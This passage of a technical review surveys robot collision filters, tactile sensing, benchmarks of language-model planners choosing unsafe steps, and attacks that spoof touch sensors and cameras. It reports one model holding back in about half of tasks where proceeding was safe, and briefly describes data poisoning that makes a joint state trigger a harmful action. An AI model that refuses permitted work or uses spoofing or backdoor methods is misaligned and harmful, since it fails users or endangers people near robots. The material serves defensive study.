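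In a test on a small real arm, a person moved the hazard by hand. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without. If the filter made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 3 to 11 would occur about 1% of the time. The conditions weren't identical, though, because the hazard's path varied from run to run.

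Separate tests changed one part of the filter at a time:

| Hazard | Filter | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | None | 83.44% |
| | Gripper only | 31.31% |
| | Gripper, wrist and forearm | 25.19% |
| Moving 300 mm in one direction | None | 45.99% |
| | Hazard's position fixed at the start | 30.29% |
| | Hazard's position tracked | 22.44% |
| | Exact shape and position from the simulator | 18.43% |

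With stationary hazards, most of the benefit came from guarding the gripper. Guarding the wrist and forearm as well prevented collisions in another 6% of runs, but better measurements would have helped more. With exact information about the hazard, the gripper-only filter had collisions in 21.94% of runs and the multi-link filter in 14.44%.

With the moving hazard, about two thirds of the reduction came from applying the rule to a single measurement taken at the start, and the rest came from tracking. This split is approximate because the versions with fixed and tracked positions also used different names for the hazard. In a separate test that used the same names throughout, tracking lowered the collision rate from 30.29% to between 22.76% and 24.84% when the filter updated the position at least once a second.

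Updating the hazard's position 20 times a second was no better than updating it once a second. At 50 millimetres per second, the hazard moves only 5 centimetres in a second, and the tracker misplaced it by about as much however often it ran. With an update every four seconds, collisions were almost as frequent as with no updates at all. Rerunning the detector periodically didn't help either, because the filter rejected any new position more than 5 centimetres from the last accepted one.

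The rule accounts for the robot's motion but not the hazard's, and this omission, like infrequent updates, matters more when the hazard moves faster. If the hazard approaches at speed w, the robot's approach speed should be at most αh − w, rather than αh. When the gap h is smaller than w/α, this limit is negative and the robot has to back away. That distance is 5 millimetres for a hazard moving at 50 millimetres per second and 10 centimetres for a person's hand moving at 1 metre per second. Without the extra term, the filter would still let the arm move toward the hand within that distance. Agarwal and Raghunathan suggest adding such a term in future work.

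### Deciding what to avoid

A filter protects only the objects it treats as hazards. AEGIS and the multi-link filter each choose one object at the start of a run, so they don't protect a second glass or a person who walks up later. In 6 of the 624 runs with the 300-millimetre movement, the vision-language model gave a plausible but wrong name, and the multi-link filter guarded a different object. The average collision rate was the same as with the correct name, so the mistake couldn't be detected from the average. Something may also block the camera, or someone may deliberately deceive it.

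*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. Its filter, KNOWS, treats every tracked object as a hazard except the one the policy is about to handle. It identifies that object from the policy's attention weights, which determine how much each part of an image influences the network's calculations. A large network has many sets of these weights, called heads. In π0.5, one head consistently gave high weight to the object the robot was approaching. If no object clearly stands out, KNOWS treats all of them as hazards.

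The filter uses the attention weights only to identify which object to exclude. It gets the positions of all the objects from a separate image model and depth measurements, and updates them at every step. Reading the attention takes 0.8 milliseconds, but the whole process takes 49 of the 50 milliseconds available per step.

Park and colleagues added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO and compared KNOWS with a filter that received the obstacle's exact position at the start but never updated it. Both methods guarded only the gripper. The table shows their results averaged over the four groups of tasks.

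| | No filter | Position fixed at the start | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, stationary obstacles | 82% | 21% | 27% |
| Collisions, moving obstacles | 76% | 71% | 27% |
| Safe success, stationary obstacles | 16% | 59% | 57% |
| Safe success, moving obstacles | 21% | 26% | 56% |

The outdated position was almost useless here but prevented many collisions in the 300-millimetre test described above, probably because the hazards moved in different directions. Without a filter, the policy hit the 300-millimetre hazard much less often than a stationary one (46% compared with 83%), so that hazard was probably moving out of the way. The obstacles in the KNOWS test moved in ways that made a collision more likely. The value of up-to-date sensing therefore depends on the hazard's direction as well as its speed.

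Using the policy's attention also creates a new way to fail. If the policy mistakes a glass for the bowl it should pick up, its attention will probably be on the glass, and KNOWS will stop preventing collisions with it. A filter that identifies hazards separately from the policy doesn't inherit this mistake, although it can make others.

### When no safe command is left

When no command satisfies all the conditions, for example because the arm is between two hazards, KNOWS stops the arm. The multi-link filter instead executes the policy's original command and records the event, so it gives no protection at that moment. Stopping is usually safer for a fixed arm, although a moving hazard can still hit it.

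A filter can also leave the robot stuck while preventing a collision. If the policy commands a movement toward a glass, the closest safe command may be to stand still, and the policy may then output the same command again. In the tests with stationary hazards, guarding the gripper, wrist and forearm raised the share of runs that avoided the hazard but failed the task from 1.5% to 21.9%.

English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, tried to avoid such dead ends by checking a whole action chunk instead of one command. After each of the ten steps in which π0.5 turns noise into a chunk, their method predicts the gripper's position following each of the next ten commands and checks this condition:

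hⱼ ≥ (1 − γ) hⱼ₋₁

Here hⱼ is the gap after command j, minus a safety margin of 1 centimetre. With γ set to 0.9, hⱼ may shrink by at most 90% per command. If the chunk breaks the condition, the method makes the smallest correction that fixes it, and the policy continues refining the corrected chunk. The robot can therefore start to steer around a glass about half a second in advance.

On SafeLIBERO, with corrections only to the gripper's position, 82.8% of runs were collision-free and 81.6% completed the task. The figures for AEGIS in the equivalent setting were 77.9% and 68.1%. Success improved most on the longest tasks, from 43.8% to 76.8%.

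The comparison favours the new method because that method took the obstacle's position from the simulator. The AEGIS figures match those in *VLSA*, where the filter had to locate the obstacle with cameras. Knowing the exact position might explain the 5-point difference in collisions, but it is less likely to explain the 13.5-point difference in task success, since exact information about the hazard raised success by only about one point in the 300-millimetre test.

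### Collisions in successful navigation

Mobile robots have a similar problem with walls and furniture. Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, tested six navigation programs that follow written directions through simulated homes. On their main set of 1,839 routes, between 38.5% and 56.8% of each program's successful runs included at least one collision. The program with the highest success rate, 67.5%, also had the largest share of successful runs with a collision.

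Those figures come from the simulator's usual setting, in which a robot that hits a wall slides along it. When Pham and colleagues made walls block the robot instead, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. Some of the programs' apparent skill therefore depended on being able to slide along walls.

They then looked for signals that could predict a collision within the next three movements. They scored each signal by how often it ranked a moment before a collision as riskier than a safe moment, so guessing scores 0.5. Distances from depth cameras scored 0.76 to 0.83, and a record of where the robot had already got stuck scored 0.86 to 0.98. Using the navigation programs' own output scores as the signal gave only 0.30 to 0.67. These results are compatible with those for KNOWS, which uses a policy's internal attention to identify its target and measures distances separately.

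Pham and colleagues built a guard from the two better signals. It blocks a forward step if the depth cameras show less than 5 centimetres of clearance, or if the robot has already failed to move forward from the same position and heading. The robot then turns toward a clear path, and the navigation program resumes. The following results are for one program, with sliding turned off:

| Guard | Success | Success without a collision |
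|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 29.1% |
| Record of failed movements only | 57.6% | 29.1% |
| Depth only | 52.9% | 39.2% |
| Both | 57.4% | 39.2% |
| Exact map of the obstacles | 62.6% | 61.3% |

The record of failed movements is a simple form of body feedback, because the robot only has to measure its own motion. It helped the robot get free and finish more routes, but it didn't increase the share of runs without a collision, because the robot has to hit something before it can record a failure. The increase in that share came entirely from the depth cameras. Results were much better with an exact map, which suggests that most of the remaining collisions were with obstacles the guard failed to detect.

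The benchmark counts a collision whenever the simulator shortens a forward movement at a boundary, so brushing a sofa counts the same as hitting a glass door. Nothing in the simulated homes moves. The guard also needs depth measurements in all directions, and no one has tested it on a real robot.

### Skins that sense nearby objects

A camera beside the robot can lose sight of a hazard when the arm moves in front of it, and a camera on the wrist can't cover the elbow. Proximity sensors on the robot's surface measure distance from the parts that might hit something. The two main types work differently:

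- Capacitive sensors detect how a nearby object changes the electrical charge that a conductive surface can hold. *Sensor-Based Control for Collaborative Robots* describes a robot arm that used them to change its position and speed when a person approached.
- Time-of-flight sensors send out a pulse of light, usually infrared, and time its return. The timing has to be extremely precise, because light travels to an object 1 centimetre away and back in 67 trillionths of a second.

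Companies already sell proximity-sensing skins. *Proximity Sensing Electronic Skin* lists Fogale Robotics and Yuejiang Technology among those offering them for robot arms.

A sensor on a robot arm also detects the arm itself. To account for this, Sifferman, Gupta and Gleicher (2025), in *Efficient Detection of Objects Near a Robot Manipulator via Miniature Time-of-Flight Sensors*, recorded one sensor's measurements in 2,304 arm positions with nothing nearby, which took about ten hours. Their program then looks for differences from those recordings. It can detect a finger near the arm even when the arm fills the sensor's view.

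The prototype is still too slow to detect many collisions in time. It produced 3.5 readings a second, so an arm moving at 250 millimetres per second would travel about 7 centimetres between readings. The delay came from transferring the sensor's data, as the calculation took less than a millisecond. The arm's shiny metal acted as a mirror and caused false detections, so Sifferman and colleagues covered it with masking tape. They tested only detection and did not connect the sensor to the robot's controls.

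Borelli, Giovinazzo and colleagues, in *Generating Whole-Arm Avoidance Motion Through Localized Proximity Sensing*, did connect sensors to an arm's controls. They put time-of-flight sensors on one link and used a geometric model of the whole robot to find the part closest to an obstacle, even if that part had no sensors. The arm then tries to open the gap at this speed:

speed = obstacle's speed + λ (d_min + Δ − d)

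Here d is the current distance, d_min the smallest distance allowed, Δ a buffer and λ a gain. Unlike the multi-link filter, this rule includes the obstacle's speed. The controller gives avoidance priority over the task, so the arm continues toward its goal only in ways that don't interfere with avoidance.

The tests included an interaction task with 20 participants. Moving the links without sensors out of the way, as well as those with sensors, increased the distance between the robot and its surroundings by up to 100 millimetres. The method can't respond to something approaching from a direction that no sensor covers.

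More detailed sensing doesn't always make avoidance easier to learn. In *Move, don't think*, Kohlbrenner, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026) trained simulated humanoids with 64 proximity sensors to dodge balls thrown from 2 to 3 metres away at 4 to 6 metres per second, which left about a third to three quarters of a second to move. In one version, each sensor covered a wide area and reported only that something was near and how far away it was. In another, each sensor had a narrow view divided into 64 zones.

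Averaged over all of training, robots with the simple sensors scored 0.52 out of 1 for success at a range of 2 metres, while those with the detailed sensors never exceeded 0.02. Reducing each detailed sensor's output to the nearest distance it measured made learning much faster. The networks were deliberately small and the training was short, so a larger network might make better use of the detail. The simulated sensors also had no noise or delay, so the results don't show how well a real robot would dodge.

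Distance sensors can miss things, so a robot may need touch sensors as well. *HARMONIOUS* (2023) describes a real humanoid that combines a camera, proximity sensors and a tactile skin, and moves away from whatever any of them detects. In one test, something hit its torso and upper arm outside the camera's view, and only the tactile skin registered the collision.

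## What better planning prevents and what it misses

No touch sensor or collision filter would stop a robot from gently leaving a knife within a child's reach. The planner has to prevent that by choosing different steps.

### Two ways to put down a knife

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot told to put down a knife while a child is nearby. In one plan, the robot leaves the knife on the table. In another, it puts the knife in a drawer and closes the drawer. Both plans carry out the instruction, but only the second keeps the knife away from the child. The instruction is harmless, so screening for harmful requests would not distinguish between the two plans.

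The DESPITE benchmark contains 12,279 planning tasks based on household-task datasets, US emergency-room injury records and a database of social norms. A language model converted this material into formal planning problems, and people reviewed every problem that passed automatic checks. Each task lists the goal, the available actions, and what each action requires and changes. It also describes the surroundings in statements such as "a child is near the table". The planner receives this information but not the rules that define danger.

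A program checks a plan by running through it step by step with a danger counter that starts at zero. The counter rises whenever an action meets its danger condition. For example, placing a knife on the table raises the counter only if a child is near the table. A plan counts as safe if it reaches the goal with the counter still at zero. The same plan always gets the same result, which isn't guaranteed when a language model judges the plan.

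### Planning ability and danger awareness

"Better planning" can mean finding steps that work or choosing steps that do no harm. Zhang and colleagues measured these separately for 23 language models on 1,044 difficult tasks. Planning ability is the share of tasks for which the model finds a plan that reaches the goal. Danger avoidance is the share of plans that trigger no danger, whether or not they would work. To measure danger avoidance, the program makes each action possible before running it, so a model that forgets to open a drawer can still get credit for choosing the drawer.

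The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro, failed to find a working plan for only 0.4% of the tasks, but it produced dangerous plans for about 28%. The paper gives both 28.3% and 28.7% for this figure. Its scores for each type of danger imply 28.4% (296 plans), and the higher figure seems to include the four tasks for which the model found no working plan. The rate for ordinary chores is probably lower, because Zhang and colleagues chose tasks that were hard for a panel of seven models.

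Among the 18 models with publicly available weights, planning ability ranged from 0.4% to 99.3% and rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Danger avoidance stayed between 38% and 57% and rose by only 4.5 points per tenfold increase. Llama-3.1-405B, which is more than 100 times as large as Llama-3.2-3B, found working plans for 52.5% of the tasks, compared with 0.5% for the smaller model, but its danger avoidance was 52.0%, compared with 41.4%.

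Model size doesn't fully explain how well models plan. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp found working plans for 51.4% of the tasks when it answered directly and for 99.3% when it first reasoned at length. Reasoning improved its danger avoidance much less, from 46.4% to 56.9%.

Three proprietary reasoning models avoided danger far more often: GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting in 81.4% of tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73.7% and Gemini 3 Pro in 71.6%. Proprietary training alone was not enough, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 found working plans for 93.0% of the tasks but avoided danger in only 50.3%. The companies publish too little about their training methods to explain the difference.

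### Multiplying the two

Zhang and colleagues found that a simple product comes close to the share of tasks that a model completes safely:

safe completion ≈ planning ability × danger avoidance

For GPT-5 this gives 0.995 × 0.814 = 0.810, which matches the measured value. The table also includes DeepSeek and two models with weaker planning ability.

| Model | Planning ability | Danger avoidance | Predicted safe completion | Measured safe completion |
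|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, highest reasoning setting | 99.5% | 81.4% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with reasoning | 99.3% | 56.9% | 56.5% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 52.5% | 52.0% | 27.3% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, with reasoning | 22.5% | 49.8% | 11.2% | 3.2% |

The close match in the first two rows is weak evidence for the formula. When almost every plan works, the share of plans that avoid danger is nearly the same as the share that both work and avoid danger, so the formula can hardly be wrong. The lower rows are a harder test, and there the formula predicts too many safe completions.

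One possible reason is that a broken plan can avoid danger by accident, by leaving out the step that would have caused harm. Even an empty plan would count as avoiding danger. Safe plans typically need one more step than dangerous ones, which gives a weak planner another chance to fail. Human judgments of whether the model had tried to avoid the danger matched the automatic score for all 50 plans sampled, so accidental avoidance may be uncommon. But if it does raise the weakest planners' scores, danger awareness improves with model size more than the nearly flat scores suggest.

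The formula shows that the strongest planners have more to gain from safer plans than from finding working plans more often. GPT-5's safe completion would rise by about 0.4 percentage points if it found a working plan every time, and by 18.5 points if all its working plans were safe.

### Why more touch data would not have fixed these plans

The models in DESPITE already had the relevant facts as text. In the knife example, touch and force readings could not have added any information about the child.

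Zhang and colleagues argue more broadly that a model that plans unsafely from a complete and unambiguous description is unlikely to improve with richer input. They also found that adding between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to the descriptions of 50 tasks reduced danger avoidance by an average of 10.9 percentage points across seven models. GPT-5-mini still found working plans almost every time, but its danger avoidance fell by 24.4 points. Irrelevant sensor readings might distract a planner in the same way, but the experiment did not test that.

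Outside the benchmark, a real robot first has to detect that a child is nearby, so better perception can prevent some of these failures. But the robot needs to perceive the room and the people in it, and touch and joint sensors hardly help with that.

Other tasks do require a measurement. In one, a kitchen robot adds salt without checking how salty the dish already is. According to Zhang and colleagues, safe plans for physical dangers typically add a sensor check or change a setting. The sensor is essential in these cases, but it prevents harm only if the planner includes a step that uses it.

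Some dangers have no corresponding sensor reading. For example, a delivery robot that interrupts a church service violates a social norm it would have to infer from the situation. GPT-5 safely completed 86.9% of the tasks with physical dangers, but only 63.5% of those with social dangers such as loss of privacy.

### Recognising a hazard and planning around it

A second benchmark, *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026), further tests whether missing information is the problem, because it also describes the whole scene to the models in writing. Nine language models first judged whether single actions were safe, such as wiping a stove burner that might be hot. They then planned 243 household tasks in scenes with an average of 96 objects and 12 potential hazards. A simulator carried out each plan and checked for hazards along the way and at the end.

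The table shows four of the models. Safe success means that the model completed the task without triggering or leaving behind any hazard.

| Model | Unsafe actions recognised | Task success, basic prompt | Safe success, basic prompt | Safe success, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 93.4% | 35.8% | 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4% | 82.3% | 25.9% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.4% | 83.1% | 25.1% | 53.1% |
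| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 55.6% | 15.6% | 31.3% |

Gemini recognised nearly every unsafe action when asked about it directly, yet most of its plans contained a hazard. This is partly because each scene had many hazards to avoid. If a planner avoids each of 12 hazards 92% of the time, independently, it avoids all of them in 37% of scenes. With the basic prompt, Gemini's plans were free of hazards in 37.5% of tasks, whether or not the plans succeeded. The questions about single actions also included a general safety reminder, which the basic planning prompt lacked.

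Better prompts more than doubled Gemini's safe success without adding facts about the scene, which suggests that Gemini often had the knowledge it needed but did not apply it. The best prompt included examples of safe plans and a list of safety guidelines, and asked the model to look for hazards in its first plan and revise it. However, the guidelines summarised the hazards in the dataset, so they also gave Gemini clues about what the simulator would check. Some of those hazards were mild, such as a cabinet left open.

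Farag and colleagues also ran preliminary tests in which models alternated between planning and acting, so that they could respond to the result of each step. Alternating brought no significant improvement, probably because the models had a full description of the scene from the start. This finding supports the inference from DESPITE, but only for hazards that a planner can identify from information it already has.

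### Results for newer models

CAPSafe appeared in October 2026, but its models belong to the same generation as those in DESPITE. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, tested newer ones on single images and image sequences taken from AI-generated videos. For each task, the model has to choose the right kind of response:

- proceed, refuse or ask a question
- proceed with precautions
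- recover from a failure, or call a person (in image sequences only)

The model also has to identify the risk and propose a suitable next action. An answer counts as correct only if every part that applies is right. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 56.1% on single images and 61.5% on sequences. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% and 57.2%.

These scores aren't directly comparable with those from DESPITE, because these tasks use images and another language model grades the answers. Many of the errors are harmless because they come from too much caution. On single images, Opus 5.5 told the robot simply to proceed in 4.6% of the tasks that called for a refusal, a question or precautions, but it held back in 49.2% of the tasks where the robot could safely have proceeded.

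Even a recent model can identify a risk correctly and still respond badly. When image sequences called for precautions, GPT-6 Astra often chose to take them and identified the risk correctly. In 27.1% of the cases where it did both, its proposed action or precautions were inadequate.

More observation also helped with the image sequences. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.4% with the full sequence and 43.1% with only the latest image, which may not show that an earlier attempt failed or that a hazard is getting worse. The extra information was visual, though, and none of the tasks included touch or force readings.

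### What a planner cannot know in advance

In DESPITE and CAPSafe, an action always has its listed effect when its requirements are met, so a drawer that can open always does. Real drawers sometimes jam, and a planner can't avoid a jam it has no way to predict. When Brouwer and colleagues had a robot reach into a packed cabinet, objects could wedge against the walls, out of the camera's view.

In *Manipulation in Clutter with Whole-Arm Tactile Sensing*, Jain, Killpack and colleagues (2013) set up a similar situation by hiding rigid blocks of wood behind plastic leaves. The robot's arm could push the leaves aside but not the blocks. Even when an object is visible, a camera gives only limited information about whether it will bend, slide or stay put.

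A planner can still prepare for the unknown by scheduling a check, such as having the robot pull a drawer lightly, read the force and pull harder only if the drawer moves. *A Tactile-based Interactive Motion Planner for Robots in Unknown Cluttered Environments* (2025) builds on this idea. Its robot touches objects with an electronic skin, estimates how they respond to pressure and uses those estimates to plan its motion. At speeds of 1 to 7 centimetres per second, the force of first contact averaged about 1 N. In a cabinet with no collision-free path, the robot enlarged the space it could move through by 37.5%.

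### Touch compared with planning

The nearest thing to a direct comparison is more than ten years old. Jain and colleagues simulated an arm with three joints and touch sensors along its surface. It had to reach a target among up to 20 fixed and 20 movable obstacles, without a map. At each step, the controller looked for the small movement that would bring the hand closest to the goal while satisfying this condition at every contact:

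measured force + stiffness × further movement into the contact ≤ 5 N

For example, if the arm is already pressing with 3 newtons on something with a stiffness of 1 newton per millimetre, it may move another 2 millimetres in that direction. The controller plans only one step ahead, but the arm can still slide around an obstacle or push it aside.

The team compared this with an equally soft arm that used touch only to stop when a contact force exceeded 100 N. They also ran a motion planner that had an exact map and ignored the movable obstacles. The table gives the results of 2,420 simulated trials.

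| | Touch used only to stop | Touch used to steer, one reach | Touch used to steer, up to six reaches | Planner with exact map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 30.5% | 78.6% | 91.1% | 98.2% |
| Average peak force | 72.0 N | 13.3 N | 20.1 N | not measured |

Using touch to steer raised the success rate by 48 percentage points and cut the average peak force by more than 80%. Both versions had the same sensors, so the improvement came from what the controller did with the readings. Letting the robot withdraw and start again from elsewhere, a simple kind of planning, added 12.5 points but also raised the average peak force by about half.

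The planner's 98.2% is how often a path existed with every movable obstacle removed. It is an estimate of the best possible result, not a rival robot's performance, and Jain and colleagues warn that it may be too optimistic. Touch came within about 7 points of that estimate, but the experiment does not show how often a planner using ordinary cameras would have succeeded or how hard its robot would have pushed.

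The team also used the leaves and hidden blocks to test a real robot with touch sensors on its forearm. When the robot used touch to steer, it reached three of five targets, and none of its 20 attempts exceeded the 15 N safety threshold. When it used touch only to stop, it reached one target and exceeded the threshold in 19 of 20 attempts.

### Adding a planner to a robot guided by touch

*A Robotic System for Reaching in Dense Clutter* (Bhattacharjee, Grice and colleagues, 2014) added a planner to this approach. The robot first reached for the target by touch, then tried again from a different starting position if it got stuck. As it moved, it classified each contact as leaf or trunk and recorded the contact on a map. If both reaches failed, the planner used the map to look for a path around the trunks.

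The robot reached its target in 16 of 21 attempts, 10 by touch alone and 6 after planning. Of the 11 attempts in which touch alone was not enough, three failed before the robot could start planning, and planning succeeded in six of the other eight. Successful reaches took an average of 12 seconds without planning and 86 seconds with it.

That is a good result for the planner, especially since it received only the attempts in which touch-guided reaching had failed. But the planner used a map built from touch data, so the experiment can't show how well it would have done without the touch sensors. The experiment supports trying a fast, touch-guided reach first and using slower planning when that fails.

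### A recent test of touch and motion planning

*TACTIC* is the closest thing to a recent comparison. Its controller repeatedly generates many candidate movements, predicts the contact each would cause, and carries out the start of the best one. Its contact-aware sampling favours candidates that change the force at existing contacts and excludes those that push further into a contact already above the force limit.

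The researchers tested the system with one part removed at a time, in a simulated maze of cylinders where the arm often had to touch something to get through. They measured force violations by counting the time steps in which the force exceeded the limit.

| Version | Success | Average force violations |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 87.2% | 39.0 |
| No touch readings | 72.1% | 55.1 |
| No touch readings or map of nearby surfaces | 63.5% | 84.4 |
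| No contact-aware sampling | not reported | 111.9 |
| Predictions from arm geometry only | 43.6% | 79.9 |
| Predictions from a learned model only | 64.1% | 108.3 |

Removing touch readings raised the number of force violations by 41%, while removing contact-aware sampling nearly tripled it. These results don't cleanly show whether better motion planning or touch prevents more excessive force, because contact-aware sampling itself uses touch readings to locate contacts. If removing those readings had left the sampling with no contact information, the version without touch should have had at least as many violations as the one without contact-aware sampling. It had about half as many, which suggests that the sampling still received some contact information.

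The violation counts also varied so widely from run to run that it would take roughly 100 runs per version to distinguish 39.0 from 55.1 with reasonable confidence. The counts depend on duration too, since a slow run has more time steps in which to exceed the limit. Successful runs averaged 22 seconds with the full system and 72 seconds with predictions from arm geometry alone.

Tests in a real version of the maze showed how much the route can affect force violations. A policy trained by imitation usually entered from above instead of moving its arm between the cylinders, and it had no violations in five attempts, while *TACTIC* averaged 70.3. The gentler route was much slower, but it wasn't clearly less successful, since the imitation policy reached the goal twice and *TACTIC* three times.

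Some researchers now argue against treating planning and control as separate. *Virtual model control for compliant reaching under uncertainties* (2026) proposes a single controller for both, which gives up some precision in movement to control how the robot responds to contact. When such a robot avoids a collision, it may not be possible to tell how much was due to planning and how much to feedback.

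No recent study appears to improve touch sensing and planning separately and together on one robot and test every version on the same hazards. *TACTIC* varies parts of a motion planner, not a language model's ability to recognize danger. DESPITE, CAPSafe and EmbodiSafety test that ability, but without a touch-sensing robot.

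## False readings, from faults to spoofing

A robot that adjusts its force to a sensor reading will also adjust it to a wrong reading. Suppose a gripper closes until its fingertip sensor shows a target force. If the sensor has a constant error e, the gripper settles at:

true force = target force − e

Suppose a gripper closes until its force sensor reads 2 N. If the sensor reads 1 N too low, the gripper squeezes with 3 N, and if it reads 1 N too high, the gripper squeezes with only 1 N and may drop the object. If the signal sticks at zero, the gripper keeps closing until its motor reaches a limit.

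A simple reflex tightens the grip each time the sensor reports a slip, so false alarms can add up. At 0.5 N per alarm, ten of them add 5 N. Such a reflex can do damage even when the slip is real. In *FORTH* (2026), it kept tightening after a slip until it crushed the object, whereas a controller that relaxed its grip afterwards added only 2.26 N.

### Noise, drift and lost signals

Most wrong readings have ordinary causes. The touch-sensing finger in *Robot Learning with Sparsity and Scarcity* (2025) registered false contacts in about 0.1% of time steps, which at 50 readings a second is one every 20 seconds on average. It also misplaced real contacts by 1 to 2 millimetres.

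A controller can easily filter out isolated errors like these by waiting for five readings in a row before it accepts a contact, which takes 0.1 seconds at the same rate. But in the earlier example of a stiff arm pressing at 10 millimetres per second, the force rises by 5 N in that time.

Such a filter doesn't catch drift, because every reading is wrong by about the same amount. The wrist sensor in Lee's battery-case experiment drifted by about 1 N a day. That matters little for a 15 N limit if someone resets the sensor every morning, but two days of drift in one direction could equal the force needed to hold a light box.

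The cause of drift depends on the sensor. *PhantomTac* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of spoofed touch sensors, notes that humidity and temperature affect capacitive sensors. Resistive sensors drift with age and show hysteresis, meaning the same force gives different readings when it is rising and when it is falling. Soft surfaces also wear out, sometimes within hours of continuous rubbing.

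A constant offset can also make a slip detector give false readings, because engineers set its threshold by calibration. On recordings from real sensors, *FORTH* found false-positive rates of 2.4% and 3.1% before any slip had begun, depending on which of two measures the detector used.

Few studies have measured what such faults do to a learned policy. *WiTac* (2026) added random noise to touch images, with a standard deviation of 3 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and left the wrist camera and joint readings unchanged. The noise changed the policy's internal features and its commanded movements. WiTac's touch encoder, which also draws on wrist-camera information, reduced the change in features by 36 to 44% across four tasks. These results measure stability inside the network, so they don't show how many batteries or plugs the robot would have mishandled.

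A lost signal may be more dangerous than a noisy one, because a dead sensor that outputs zero gives the same reading as a working one touching nothing. The cabinet experiment by Brouwer and colleagues doesn't show how a policy would respond to this failure, because their policy without force readings received zeros throughout training and never learned to rely on the signal.

### Three attacks on touch sensors

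Attackers can cause the same kinds of error deliberately by spoofing sensors. In *GhostTac*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) altered the readings of 15 touch sensors from eight manufacturers without touching them. They could raise or lower every sensor's reading and completely disable 13 of the 15.

They then tested a real robot arm whose hand adjusted its grip by touch. When the readings were too low, the hand squeezed too hard and deformed a paper cup and a silicone model of a human hand. When the readings were too high, it loosened its grip and dropped glass bottles and an intravenous infusion device. Both attacks worked in all ten trials. The team also made a slip detector report slips that weren't happening and miss real ones, again in ten trials each. Without interference, the detector had classified all 20 test events correctly.

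The hand released a plastic bottle when its sensing points read an average of 7 grams too high, but visibly squeezed it only when they read 20 grams too low. Ordinary calibration errors of the same size would presumably have the same effects on this controller.

PhantomTac affects sensors that measure force through changes in a magnetic field. Zhang and colleagues tested it on a robot arm that picked up a small paper box. In 20 trials without interference, the arm never dropped or damaged the box. It normally reached its target grip after 6.5 seconds. When the readings were too high, they reached the target at 4.5 seconds, before the arm had a firm hold, and it dropped the box on the way. When the readings were too low, they took about 9 seconds to reach the target, and the arm had crushed the box by then.

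In a second test, a humanoid reached towards a vase and was supposed to stop at the first touch. A reading that was too high made it retreat before touching anything, while one that was too low made it keep pushing until the vase fell over.

The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time when the gripper was within 8 millimetres of the expected position, and less often beyond that. This rate is for the version that makes readings too high, which causes weak grips and drops. The paper gives no comparable rate for crushing. Both robots followed fixed paths and relied on touch alone to detect contact, which made them easier to mislead than a robot that compares several sensors.

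The evidence in *Phantom Force* (Kong, Zhang and Chau, 2026) is more preliminary. On a real fingertip sensor, interference raised the measured force to 9.2 times its true value on average, though the factor varied widely. A program that had identified weights from the readings with 95% precision got none right under attack.

The false loss of grip appeared only in simulation. The gripper held an object with about 35 N while its reported force dropped to nearly zero. Kong and colleagues infer that a robot would tighten its grip in response and might crush the object, but the true force stayed constant in the simulation. The simulation also assumed that the reading would fall, whereas on the real sensor it rose by a large amount on average.

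| | Measured on real hardware | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| GhostTac | Objects deformed or dropped, false slip alarms, missed slips | Injury to people, accidents in hospitals |
| PhantomTac | Box crushed or dropped, vase knocked over | Similar damage by robots with other magnetic sensors |
| Phantom Force | Wrong force readings, failed weight recognition | Crushed objects, dangerous loads dropped |

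None of these experiments measured an injury. A deformed silicone hand shows that the robot squeezed harder than it should have, but not whether the force would have hurt someone.

### Robots without touch sensors can be misled too

A robot without touch sensors can still be spoofed through its cameras if its policy relies on them. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots controlled by large AI models, describes sensor spoofing as a threat that these robots inherited from older robots.

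In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of physical interference with cameras and two with microphones. Four VLAs controlled a real arm to pick up and place a block, with ten attempts for each combination of model and attack. The models succeeded in 33 of 40 attempts without interference, but in 12 of 240 with interference aimed at the cameras. Some failures were physically dangerous because the gripper let go of objects or the arm hit its surroundings.

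In simulation, the three VLAs that used several cameras held up much better than OpenVLA, which relies more on a single view. Lu and colleagues attribute part of this robustness to the extra cameras and, for one model, to proprioception. On the real arm, most of the advantage disappeared. Under camera interference, one model with several cameras still succeeded in 11 of 60 attempts, but the other two succeeded only once between them. More sensors of the same type may therefore give little protection if the same interference affects them all.

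A camera-guided robot can fail without a sophisticated attack. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) shone a simulated spotlight on the workspace of a small VLA called SmolVLA. Randomly chosen lighting cut its success rates on three sets of tasks from 81% to 15%, from 89% to 8% and from 58% to 22%. Lighting chosen to cause failure cut all three to zero. Much of the weakness therefore came from poor tolerance of unfamiliar lighting, which a robot could encounter by accident.

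False touch readings offer a more direct way to change how hard a robot presses, and they can alter its grip while the camera image still looks normal. An attack can also come from the object the robot handles, as PhantomTac shows. Joint readings can be exploited too. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which someone corrupts a policy's training data so that a particular joint state triggers a harmful action.

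### What access an attacker needs

The attacks differ in how close someone has to get and how much they have to know:

| Target | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Training data or model | Influence over the data or software before the robot is used |
| Camera, through a printed pattern | A place within the camera's view, and usually a public version of the model |
| Camera or microphone, through physical interference | A position near the robot, but no knowledge of its policy |
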